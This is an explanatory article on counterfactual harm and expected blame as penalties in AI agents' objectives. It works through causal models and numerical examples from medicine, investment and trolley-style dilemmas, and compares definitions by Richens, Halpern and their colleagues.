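# Counterfactual harm aversion and blame aversion as decision objectives for AI agents

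## Two ways to penalise wrongdoing in an agent's objective

Counterfactual harm aversion and blame aversion are two ways of making an artificial agent avoid wrongdoing by changing what it maximises. An agent here is any system that chooses among actions, such as a program that sets drug doses, a self-driving car, or a language model that carries out tasks on a computer. Its designers supply a reward for doing the task well. In the simplest design, the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward, which is the average reward over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Anything the reward leaves out has no effect on the agent's choice. For example, if the reward measures only speed, the agent takes the fastest route even if doing so injures a bystander.

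A penalty is one remedy. The agent now maximises

expected task reward − λ × expected penalty

and this whole quantity is its decision objective. The designer chooses the number λ, which sets how much reward the agent gives up to avoid one unit of penalty. At λ = 0 the penalty has no effect.

One way is to penalise counterfactual harm, which is how much worse off people are than they would have been under a default action, often doing nothing. Cases in which they are better off count as zero. The idea comes from a widely held account in moral philosophy, on which an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned that account into a statistical quantity that an agent can compute before it acts. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies the same comparison to an AI's own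 beliefs about the harm its decisions cause, and argues that an observer can infer those beliefs approximately from data.

The other candidate penalty is the blame the agent expects to bear for a particular bad event, such as a patient's death. The designer names this event, the designated outcome, in advance. One measure, outcome-based blame, depends on how much more probable an action makes the outcome than an alternative would have made it. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses a measure of this kind and lowers the blame where the alternative would have required a great sacrifice from the agent. An earlier proposal, causation-based blame, which Halpern (2018) reviews in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, is the degree to which the agent should expect its action to be a cause of the outcome.

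Blame is normally assigned after the event, so an agent that is penalised for blame has to predict it before acting. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) distinguishes attributing responsibility for an outcome that has already occurred from anticipating responsibility, which means predicting which outcomes the agent might have to answer for if it follows a given plan. The agent can then choose a plan that keeps its anticipated responsibility low.

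Both kinds of penalty appear in current work. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) subtract a multiple of the harm rate from each outcome. The harm rate is the probability that the chosen action turns out worse for the individual than a reference action would have. In their example, four patients face a choice between surgery and medication at two points in time. Surgery at both points gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half the cases it leaves the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and reduces that share to a quarter, so an agent with a heavy enough penalty prefers it.

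In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) have each agent maximise its payoff minus λ times its degree of responsibility for an outcome. In their example, two self-driving vehicles approach a slippery junction and crash if neither brakes. After such a crash, the vehicle that would have stopped with probability 0.8 had it braked bears responsibility of 0.64, and the one that would have stopped with probability 0.4 bears 0.24. The remaining 0.12 is assigned to neither vehicle because it is the chance that they would have crashed even if both had braked.

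### Structural causal models

Harm and blame both depend on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. A record of what did happen does not contain that information, so the agent needs a model that does. The usual tool is a structural causal model: a set of equations saying how each variable gets its value from its causes and from background chance. Halpern explains the idea with a forest fire. Lightning may strike, an arsonist may drop a match, and either is enough to burn the forest down:

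lightning = U₁
match = U₂
fire = 1 if lightning = 1 or match = 1, and 0 otherwise

The background variables U₁ and U₂ stand for everything the model leaves unexplained, such as the weather and the arsonist's state of mind. They are the only source of chance in the model. Real lightning does not always start a fire, and a modeller could allow for that by putting a probability in the fire equation. Halpern finds it simpler to add background variables, such as the dryness of the wood, until the equations are deterministic. Once the background variables have values, solving the equations in order gives one value for every other variable.

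The equations also cover interventions. To model someone stopping the arsonist, we replace the equation for the match with match = 0 and leave the rest unchanged. The forest now burns only if lightning strikes. The equations run only from cause to effect, so if a volcano sets the forest alight, that does not make lightning strike or a match fall.

Any judgement about causes depends on such a model. Two people can accept the same definition of a cause and still disagree because one of them has included a variable that the other left out. Halpern counts this as an advantage, since they can then argue about which model describes the situation better. For an AI agent it is also a practical problem, because a penalty computed from a poor model applies to the wrong things.

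### Interventional and counterfactual probabilities

An interventional probability is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes a given action, written P(bad | do a). If lightning starts a fire on three days in ten, then P(fire | do no match), the probability of a fire if the agent lights no match, is 0.3. A researcher can estimate such a probability by assigning the action at random in many cases and counting the outcomes.

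A counterfactual probability is the probability that, in the same case and with the background unchanged, one action would lead to one outcome and another action to a different outcome. For example, if a forest burned after an arsonist dropped a match, whether it would have burned without the match depends on whether lightning struck that day. We compute the probability by keeping the background values that agree with what happened, replacing the equation for the action, and solving again. No experimenter can observe both outcomes, since nobody can both treat a patient and leave that patient untreated.

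A medical example from Richens and colleagues shows why the difference matters. A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Half of the patients whom treatment 1 fails to cure die, so P(death | do treatment 1) = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the same as P(death | do treatment 2). An agent that looks only at survival rates has no reason to prefer either treatment. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because it kills no one who would have lived without it.

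Three independent background factors generate these figures. A patient is robust to the disease with probability 0.5, resistant to treatment 1 with probability 0.4, and allergic to treatment 2 with probability 0.2. Untreated patients survive if they are robust. Patients on treatment 1 survive if they are robust or not resistant. Patients on treatment 2 survive if they are not allergic. Multiplying the probabilities gives eight kinds of patient:

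| Robust to disease | Resistant to treatment 1 | Allergic to treatment 2 | Patients per 100 | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 4 | lives | lives | dies |
| yes | yes | no | 16 | lives | lives | lives |
| yes | no | yes | 6 | lives | lives | dies |
| yes | no | no | 24 | lives | lives | lives |
| no | yes | yes | 4 | dies | dies | dies |
| no | yes | no | 16 | dies | dies | lives |
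| no | no | yes | 6 | dies | lives | dies |
| no | no | no | 24 | dies | lives | lives |

Adding up a single column gives an interventional probability of death, which is 50 in a hundred without treatment and 20 in a hundred with either treatment. A counterfactual probability requires comparing two columns within the same row. The patients who die under treatment 2 but would have lived untreated are those who are both robust and allergic, 4 + 6 = 10 in a hundred, a probability of 0.1. There are no such patients for treatment 1. If a patient has already died after treatment 2, the chance that she would have lived untreated is 10 in 20, or one half.

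A clinical trial would not have revealed any of this, because it would report only the three death rates, which fit many different populations. Treatment 2 would kill nobody who would otherwise have lived if every allergic patient lacked robustness, but 20 such people in every hundred treated if every allergic patient were robust. The trial data are therefore consistent with any value between 0 and 0.2, and the figure of 0.1 comes from assuming that allergy and robustness are independent. Treatment 1's figure of zero likewise depends on the assumption that the treatment does nothing when it fails to cure.

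Li and colleagues face this problem with real data. Their harm rate depends on how a patient's outcomes under two actions are related, so they assume a mathematical form for that relationship. This form includes a correlation that cannot be estimated from the data, so they advise trying a range of plausible values and checking whether the conclusions change.

### Causes that have a backup

Treatment 2 kills 20 patients in a hundred. Ten of them would have lived without it, and the disease would have killed the other ten. In the ordinary sense, the treatment also caused those other ten deaths, provided the allergic reaction killed the patients before the disease could. It was then an actual cause, meaning an event that brought about an outcome in a particular case. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) contrasts actual causes with general statements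 like "smoking causes lung cancer". Under the but-for test, the traditional legal test for an actual cause, an act causes an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. The treatment fails this test for the ten patients whom the disease would have killed anyway.

A standard philosophical example has the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and neither ever misses. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so her throw fails the but-for test, yet almost everyone regards her throw as the cause and Billy's as no cause. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome and thereby stops a backup from doing so. It is also preemption if Billy stands by and throws only if Suzy does not. If instead both rocks strike at the same instant, each hard enough to break the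 bottle, the case is one of overdetermination, and it is reasonable to call both throws causes even though neither passes the but-for test.

Halpern's 2015 definition repairs the but-for test by letting us hold some actual facts fixed. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. No similar step makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock did hit. When both rocks hit at once, removing one throw changes nothing, because the other rock still hits. The definition therefore counts the two throws together as the cause and each throw as part of a cause, whereas the earlier versions it modifies count each throw as a cause by itself.

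The verdict again depends on the model. If the only variables are who threw and whether the bottle broke, preemption and overdetermination look identical. Halpern adds a variable for whose rock hit to distinguish them. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues for a similar principle, that we may treat a possible cause as preempted only if independent evidence supports doing so. He argues that the two main theories in the tradition Halpern works in break this rule, so the boundary between preemption and overdetermination is still in dispute.

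These distinctions change the size of the penalty in an agent's objective. Treatment 2 is an actual cause of twenty deaths per hundred patients, but it leaves only ten patients worse off than no treatment would have, because the disease would have killed the other ten anyway. For an AI agent, the backup cause may be another agent that would have sent the same message or sold the same product if the first had declined. The gap between making someone worse off and causing a bad outcome can then be much wider. When do a penalty on harm and a penalty on blame rank the same options differently?

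## Counterfactual harm as a penalty

Comparing the two penalties requires an exact formula for each. The formula for harm comes from the counterfactual comparative account, which compares how a person fares with how she would have fared without the action. Philosophers discuss this account of harm more than any other, and many reject it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses two objections that the philosopher Bradley considers very serious. In the first, a thief robs someone whom a second thief was about to rob anyway. The victim would have been no better off without the first thief, so under the account the robbery did no harm. In the second, a man keeps his golf clubs instead of giving them to a friend. The friend would have been better off with the clubs, so under the account the man harmed him, though he seems only to have failed to do him a favour.

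Richens and colleagues keep the comparison but have the modeller specify the default action and a utility function, which scores each outcome by how good it is for the person affected.

### The formula

Suppose an agent takes action a in context x, which covers everything that its action cannot influence, such as a patient's medical history. Outcome y follows. Let ā stand for the default action and U for the person's utility. The harm is then

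h(a, x, y) = Σ P(ā would have led to y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default might have produced. The probability is a counterfactual one. The second factor is the person's loss if she would have been better off under the default, and zero otherwise. Swapping the two utilities gives the formula for benefit.

An agent does not know y before it acts, so it averages h over the possible outcomes to get the expected harm. In the medical example, let survival have utility 1 and death utility 0, and let the default be no treatment. The harm is then 1 if a patient dies with the treatment but would have lived without it, and 0 otherwise. The expected harm is therefore the probability of such a death, which is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2, based on the table of eight kinds of patient.

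### Why a utility maximiser is indifferent to harm

For any two numbers u and v,

max(0, u − v) − max(0, v − u) = u − v

Let u be a person's utility under the agent's action and v her utility under the default in the same case. The first term is then the benefit and the second is the harm. Averaging over all cases gives

E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = expected benefit − expected harm

where E[U | a] is the expected utility of action a. In every hundred patients, treatment 1 saves 30 who would have died and kills nobody who would have lived. Treatment 2 saves 40 and kills 10. The difference is 30 both times, which is the rise in survival from 50% to 80%. An agent that maximises expected utility responds only to this difference, so it will accept any amount of extra harm that comes with an equal amount of extra benefit.

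Richens and colleagues therefore replace the utility with a harm-penalised utility, U − λh, where λ is the harm weight. By the equation above, its expected value is

E[U | ā] + expected benefit − (1 + λ) × expected harm

The agent now requires 1 + λ units of benefit for each unit of harm. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 for any λ, and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent prefers treatment 1 whenever λ is above zero. No treatment scores 0.5, so if treatment 1 is unavailable, the agent still prefers treatment 2 to no treatment as long as λ is below 3.

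A large enough benefit will always outweigh the harm penalty. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a hospital that could kill a healthy passer-by and use his organs to save five patients. Suppose the default is to leave him alone and each life counts as 1. Killing him then brings a benefit of 5 and a harm of 1, which raises the total utility of the six people from 1 to 5, so an agent with a harm weight below 4 would do it. The agent has to compute harm person by person, because it would find no harm if it looked only at total utility.

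### An investment assistant

Harm aversion differs from risk aversion, and Richens and colleagues use an example about money to show how. Alice has invested $80 in the stock market. Her return follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100, so in about one case in six it is negative. She asks an AI assistant to manage the investment, and the assistant finds three options:

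- multiply the investment by some number K between 0 and 20, which multiplies the return by K
- make a clever trade that adds $10 to the return with certainty
- cancel the investment and give Alice back her $80

The default is to leave the investment alone, which is the same as K = 1.

An assistant that maximises expected return chooses K = 20, for an expected $2,000. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

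A risk-averse assistant subtracts r times the variance of the return, where r is its weight on risk. Multiplying the investment by K scores 100K − 10,000rK², the clever trade scores 110 − 10,000r, and cancelling the investment scores 80. As r rises to 0.003125, the best K falls from 20 to 1.6. At that point, multiplying by 1.6 and cancelling both score 80, while the trade scores 78.75. If r rises further, the assistant cancels the investment. It doesn't make the trade at any value of r, even though the trade leaves Alice better off in every case.

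The risk-averse assistant rejects the trade because the trade leaves the market's variance in place, and the objective penalises that variance as if the assistant had caused it. The margin is narrow, and the assistant would make the trade at some values of r if the sure gain were more than $11.25. But whatever the figures, it could not distinguish losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway.

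A harm-averse assistant can make that distinction. The trade harms nobody, so it scores 110 at every λ. Raising K above 1 harms Alice only when her return would have been negative, and the expected harm is $8.33 for each unit added to K, or about $158 at K = 20. The score for K = 20 is 2,000 − 158λ, which stays above 110 until λ reaches about 11.9. Above that value, the assistant makes the trade. It never cancels or shrinks the investment, because that would lower the expected return and harm Alice whenever the market does well.

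The threshold is high because the expected benefit of multiplying by 20 is thirteen times its expected harm. An assistant with a harm weight of 10 would still risk losing Alice thousands of dollars. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a harm-averse agent may still handle risk badly, so a user like Alice might want an assistant that is averse to both harm and risk.

### Drug doses

Richens and colleagues also apply the penalty to clinical data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They use a published model, fitted to several randomised trials, of how the improvement in symptoms depends on the daily dose. The expected improvement peaks at 19.3 mg a day. Responses vary more at higher doses, which raises the chance that a patient has worse symptoms than she would have had without the drug. Utility is the improvement in symptoms, and the default is a dose of zero.

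With a harm weight of 100, the best dose falls from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. Near the peak, a lower dose gives almost as much improvement with much less harm. Giving up 0.2% of the improvement halves the expected harm, and giving up 2% removes 90% of it.

Richens and colleagues justify the seemingly extreme weight of 100 by the high ratio of benefit to harm that medicine demands. A weight this large is also needed for the penalty to have much effect, because harm is rare in their model. With their parameters, a dose of 19.3 mg gives an expected improvement of about 10.4 points on the symptom scale and an expected harm of about 0.005 points. Roughly four patients in a thousand would do worse than with no drug. The 90% reduction in harm therefore starts from a very low level. It also depends on the assumption, which no trial can test, that part of the random variation would affect a patient equally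 at every dose and so cancels out of the comparison.

For agents that take a long series of actions, Richens and colleagues propose subtracting the penalty at every step, comparing each action with what a standard policy would have done in the same situation. In medicine, the standard policy could be the treatment rules that doctors already follow.

### Choosing the default

Richens and colleagues handle the golf clubs example by measuring harm against a default action. If Alice owes Bob nothing, the default is that she keeps her clubs, so the harm of keeping them is zero. If Alice is instead a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands the clubs over. Refusing then does him a harm of 1, if having the clubs is worth 1 to him. Bob goes without clubs in both cases, but the harm differs because Alice's obligation in the second case changes the default.

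The same contrast arises in medicine. Suppose a bystander with no duty of care does not treat a patient, and the patient dies. The default is no treatment, so the bystander has done no harm, though Richens and colleagues add that failing to help may still be reprehensible. If a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1 also leaves the patient untreated, the default is treatment 1. That treatment would have saved 60% of the patients who die untreated, so the harm is 0.6.

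Changing the default can also reverse an agent's choice. The table gives the expected harm of each option under three defaults, calculated from the eight kinds of patient in the medical example.

| Default action | Harm of no treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

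If treatment 2 is the current standard and the designer makes it the default, a harm-averse agent prefers it to treatment 1. Survival is the same with either, but now only treatment 1 carries a penalty, because 16 of every 100 patients die with it who would have lived with treatment 2.

Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default. They treat it as part of the question, just as saying a drug works always means it works better than something else. This works well for someone who asks about harm after the event and can name the comparison. It is less helpful to an agent's designer, who has to choose the default in advance for every situation the agent might meet. The designer may also have to decide which causal paths count, since Richens and colleagues allow a path-specific version of harm that can leave out effects on other agents' behaviour.

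### A definition based on actual causes

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern propose a different definition, which has a default utility instead of a default action. This is a level of well-being that serves as the benchmark for the person in the situation. An action harms her if it meets two conditions:

- the outcome leaves her below the default utility
- the action, rather than some alternative, is an actual cause of this outcome rather than a better one

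Causation here follows Halpern's definition, which lets us hold some actual facts fixed while we change the action. Beckers and colleagues measure the harm by subtracting the utility of the actual outcome from the utility of the better outcome, or from the default utility if that is lower. If several alternatives qualify, they use the one that gives the largest difference.

In one of their examples, a restaurant bill is $100 and the customary tip is 20%. Alice has only $5 with her, and the restaurant accepts tips only in cash. If she leaves $5, she does the waiter no harm, because she could not have left more. If she leaves $1, the harm corresponds to the missing $4. If she had $30, she could avoid harming him by leaving $20 or more.

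The choice of default utility can change which action counts as less harmful, just as the choice of default action can. Suppose a patient can take a medicine that keeps her stable (utility 0.5) or have an operation that will either cure her (utility 1) or, with a small probability p, kill her (utility 0). If the default utility is 1, for full health, the medicine does a harm of 0.5 and the operation has an expected harm of p, so the operation is less harmful. If she has grown used to the medicine and the default is 0.5, the medicine does no harm and the operation has an expected harm of 0.5p, so the medicine is less harmful. Beckers and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage. People who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain may have different defaults in mind.

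The two definitions differ most where an action prevents something worse. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* describes a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead on a motorway and swerves into the safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. Bob's utility is 1 if he is uninjured, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car. If the default action is to drive on, Richens and colleagues' formula gives no harm, because Bob gets 0.5 instead of 0. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the car did not hit the stationary one. Without the swerve, Bob would then be uninjured, so the swerve harmed him by causing his injury. They say the harm is not strict, because driving on would have been worse, and that the manufacturer could justify the swerve on those grounds. Bob claims that he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model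 includes that option, the harm is strict.

The definitions also give different figures for the two treatments. Beckers and colleagues, taking a cure as the default utility, find that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%, rather than 0 and 10%. The 20% covers every death that treatment 2 causes, including the deaths of patients whom the disease would have killed anyway. Twenty patients in a hundred also die with treatment 1. Sixteen of them would have lived with treatment 2 and the other four would have died whatever the doctor did, so only those sixteen count as harmed. By the same reasoning, giving no treatment harms 46%, since 50 patients in a hundred die untreated and one treatment or the other would have saved all but four of them.

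Richens and colleagues object to the 16%. No patient is worse off with treatment 1 than with nothing, and medical researchers would ordinarily call it less effective than treatment 2 for some people, not harmful. Beckers and colleagues object to the zero harm assigned to giving no treatment. If treating nobody harms nobody, they argue, then doing nothing would be preferable to treatment 2, which contradicts established medical practice. That would follow for an agent that only minimised harm, but an agent with a harm-penalised utility also values survival and chooses treatment 2 over nothing unless λ is above 3.

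Another of their objections is harder to dismiss. A doctor prescribes the standard drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than her original condition. The doctor has harmed the patient, but the formula gives zero harm if prescribing that drug is the default action. Richens and colleagues answer that any action is harmless compared with itself, and that we should compare prescribing the drug with giving no treatment. This answer handles the example, but an agent whose designer has fixed the default still has no harm-based reason to avoid the default action, whatever its results.

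Richens and colleagues think that defining harm by actual causation counts too many actions as harmful. In one example, a soldier is drowning in a river while two enemy sharpshooters watch. The first will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer stays on the bank. The officer stays, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The officer could not have saved him. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier. The formula with a default action gives no harm here.

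Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action caused harm, as they define it, is likely to take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, though they expect most real cases to need only small models. Richens and colleagues reply that even the aripiprazole model has continuous doses and outcomes, too many to check one by one. Richens and colleagues' own formula is easier to compute and keeps harm separate from causation. Beckers and colleagues' definition makes actual causation a condition of harm, so a penalty based on it would overlap considerably with causation-based blame.

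### Objections and revisions since 2025

In a 2026 expansion of *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues connect the measure to a dispute about precision medicine. Dawid and Senn would treat a patient whenever treatment raises the average chance of recovery. Mueller and Pearl want to give more weight to the patients whom treatment would kill, which suggests treating only if the probability of benefit exceeds 1 + λ times the probability of harm. An agent whose utility penalises harm with weight λ follows the same rule when there are two actions and two outcomes. Dawid and Senn's rule is the case λ = 0.

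Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, show that counting who gains and who loses can produce circular preferences. Their invented example concerns latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. They rank six outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 5/6 stay latent (rank 4), 1/6 die (rank 1) |
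| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 cured with side effects (rank 5), 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant disease (rank 2) |
| Weak antibiotics | 1/6 cured without side effects (rank 6), 5/6 develop multiple-drug-resistant disease (rank 3) |

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A clinic that changed its practice whenever at least as many patients gained as lost could move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment.

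This is a good argument against comparing options by the number of people harmed, but not against harm-penalised utility. With a fixed default, each option has a single score, so preferences between options cannot form a cycle. Even if the designer updated the default after every change of practice, the current default would score exactly its expected utility, and a new option would replace it only if its expected utility were higher after subtracting the harm penalty. Every switch would therefore raise expected utility, so no series of switches could return to its starting point.

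Sawant and Stensrud would instead call a treatment harmful only if it lowers expected utility compared with the current standard. Trial data are enough to apply this test. But the test cannot distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2, and distinguishing them was the original reason for penalising harm.

Gelman and Mikhaeil give a more troubling case, to which *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) responds. A person must play Russian roulette with one of two guns. The first kills with probability 1/6 and the second with probability 1/7, so the second is the better choice. Suppose the first gun is the default and the results of the two guns are independent. The probability that switching saves a player who would have died with the first gun is 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42, and the probability that it kills a player who would have lived is 5/6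 × 1/7 = 5/42. An agent with a harm weight above 0.2 therefore keeps the more dangerous gun.

Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers can support a reasonable choice in another setting. Suppose a judge can release an arrested person or impose cash bail, and the bad outcome is rearrest instead of death. Cash bail would prevent a rearrest in about 14% of cases and cause one in about 12%, and the judge might reasonably give more weight to the people whom the court's intervention makes worse off. Koch and colleagues also prove that such preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for consistent choice under risk, provided the preferences cover what would have happened under every action as well as what did happen.

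The proof shows that harm aversion is consistent, but a consistent agent can still choose the gun more likely to kill. In roulette, only luck determines who would have survived which gun, and it is hard to see why anyone should accept a higher risk of death to avoid this sort of harm. The penalty is easier to defend for treatment 2, because the allergy is a lasting trait of particular patients.

All of these calculations need counterfactual probabilities, which trials alone do not provide. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, look for objectives that consider the alternatives but can still be estimated from trials. These objectives are additive, meaning they are sums of terms that each depend on the outcome of a single action. With three or more options, additive objectives can rank policies in ways that no ordinary objective can. The harm penalty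 is not additive, because it depends on two outcomes together.

Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent without a reliable causal model could use the highest harm consistent with the data. When the only outcomes are survival and death, this upper bound is the smaller of the probability of surviving under the default and the probability of dying under the action. An agent that uses it will never accept more harm than its weight permits. However, the bound is 0.2 for both treatment 1 and treatment 2, so the agent cannot tell them apart, and when λ is above 1.5 it leaves the patient untreated.

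## Expected blame as a penalty

A blame penalty can use outcome-based blame, which measures how much the agent raises the outcome's probability, or causation-based blame, which measures the agent's chance of being a cause. This choice determines whether the penalty needs counterfactual probabilities, as a harm penalty does. The two measures usually rise and fall together, since causing an outcome is often the surest way to make it happen. But they can move in opposite directions. In one example, a man lowers his chance of causing an explosion by making the explosion certain.

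### Outcome-based blame

Let "bad" stand for the designated outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner begin by comparing an action a with a single alternative a′:

δ(a, a′) = max{0, P(bad | do a) − P(bad | do a′)}

The blame for an action a relative to an alternative a′ is how much more probable a makes the outcome than a′ would, or zero if a′ would be no better. The overall blame for a is the largest of these values across all the alternatives open to the agent. The designer doesn't have to pick a default action, because a is compared with the best alternative.

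If a better alternative would cost the agent more, they multiply δ by 1 − (extra cost)/N, where N is larger than the cost of any action. Bob therefore bears little blame for Tom's death if he could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. A larger N gives cost less weight.

This discount makes sense when we judge people after the event, but it can misdirect an agent that is choosing what to do. Suppose a tank will leak with probability 0.5 if an agent does nothing, 0.4 if it makes a partial repair at a cost of 9, and 0 if it makes a full repair at a cost of 10. With N = 11, doing nothing receives a blame of 0.05. The partial repair receives 0.36, about eight times as much, because an agent that has already spent 9 could have prevented the leak for 1 more. The discount is also largely unnecessary in an objective, since the task reward can already include the agent's costs. *Causal Responsibility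 Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) nevertheless keeps a similar discount for decisions that people and AI systems make together, and lowers the blame when an action improves efficiency.

Without the discount, the formula becomes much simpler. The largest difference always comes from the alternative that makes the outcome least probable, so

blame(a) = P(bad | do a) − p_min

where p_min is the lowest probability that any available action can achieve. This number is the same whichever action the agent takes. Subtracting it lowers every action's score by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged, so outcome-based blame ranks actions exactly by how probable they make the outcome.

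The same thing happens in the full objective. If β is the blame weight, the counterpart of the harm weight λ, the agent maximises

expected task reward − β × P(bad | do a) + β × p_min

The last term is a constant, so it never affects which action the agent chooses. The agent behaves exactly like one whose designer deducts β from its reward whenever the bad outcome occurs, regardless of the cause. Computing the objective requires no information about what would otherwise have happened, so the impossibility theorem in the next section applies to it.

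Mu and Najib propose an objective of payoff minus λ times responsibility, which reduces to this one for a single agent. They describe a vehicle at a T-junction that is certain to arrive late if it turns left and has a 0.2 chance of arriving late if it turns right. Turning left carries a responsibility of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Turning right carries none, even if the vehicle arrives late, because turning left would not have lowered the chance of that. With λ = 10, a value they use elsewhere, the vehicle turns left only if doing so adds more than 8 units of payoff.

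Outcome-based blame has a practical advantage over harm. It uses only interventional probabilities, so a designer can estimate it from trials. In some cases past records are enough, as Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, explain. Raw records can mislead, since doctors may operate mainly on their sickest patients, and surgery then looks more dangerous than it is. But if the recorded context x includes everything that directly influenced the choice of action, then

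P(bad | do a) = Σ P(bad | a, x) × P(x)

where the sum runs over all contexts. In words, we find how often the outcome followed the action among similar cases, then average over all the kinds of case that occur. Hammond and Belle learned models of this kind from data on lung cancer staging, teamwork and trolley problems, and compared the resulting decisions with human judgement. The number of situations to add up doubles with every yes-or-no variable, so they chose a type of model that answers each query quickly and lets them skip impossible situations.

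The designer still has to describe the outcome carefully. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, six people will die if the agent does nothing. If it pulls a lever, five of them will still die, but the sixth will die with probability only 0.2. An agent that doesn't pull the lever has a blame of 0.8 for the sixth death and none for the other five. But if the designated outcome is "someone dies", its probability is 1 whether or not the agent pulls the lever. The blame is then zero either way, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to save the sixth person.

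An outcome that is too narrow causes the opposite problem. In the trolley problem, an agent can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track where it will kill one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider the agent fully to blame for that death if it diverts the trolley, even though it saves five people. If that death is the only designated outcome, an agent with a large blame weight lets the five die. A designer can avoid this by penalising each death separately. The penalties then add up to β times the expected number of deaths, minus a constant, so the agent diverts the trolley.

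The probabilities can also be wrong. A drunk driver may sincerely believe that he is unlikely to hit anyone, as may a doctor that a drug is safe when he has not read its warnings. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by the probabilities he would have had if he had read the warnings. This works for a court, which can gather the information afterwards. An agent computing its own penalty has only its current model, so if it is overconfident it will expect little blame for a dangerous action, and likewise little harm from it.

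### Causation-based blame

Outcome-based blame is zero for someone who joins in a killing that was certain to happen anyway. Causation-based blame can still be high, because that person may be one of the killers.

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, start with elections. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, every voter is a cause of the victory under the definition of causation they use, but each seems less responsible than a voter in a 6–5 win. They set a cause's degree of responsibility at

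1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause alone. After a 6–5 win, any of the six winning voters could have reversed the result by switching, so k = 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. After an 11–0 win, five others would have to switch first, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. After a 1001–0 win the figure is 1/501. Anything that is not a cause scores 0, which covers the losing side in the 6–5 vote.

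This measure assumes that we know what happened. Chockler and Halpern define blame as its expected value given what the agent knew before acting:

blame(a) = Σ P(s) × responsibility of a in situation s

Suppose a firing squad has ten excellent marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. All ten shoot and the prisoner dies. The marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a blame of 1/10. Outcome-based blame is also 1/10 here, because if one marksman held his fire, the probability of death would fall from 1 to 0.9.

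The figures separate once there are backup causes. Chockler and Halpern return to Suzy, who is about to throw a rock at a bottle and thinks four situations equally likely:

| Situation | Responsibility of Suzy's throw | Would the bottle break without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Billy has already broken the bottle | 0 | yes |
| Both rocks will hit at the same instant | 1/2 | yes |
| Suzy's rock will hit before Billy's | 1 | yes |
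| Billy will not throw | 1 | no |

Averaging the second column gives a causation-based blame of 5/8, or 0.625. Her throw makes a difference only in the last situation, so her outcome-based blame is 0.25. The causation-based figure depends on the rules for counting changes. In the third situation, her responsibility is 1 only if we allow a case where Billy throws and misses, though he never misses. If we rule that out, her responsibility there drops to 1/2 and her blame to 0.5.

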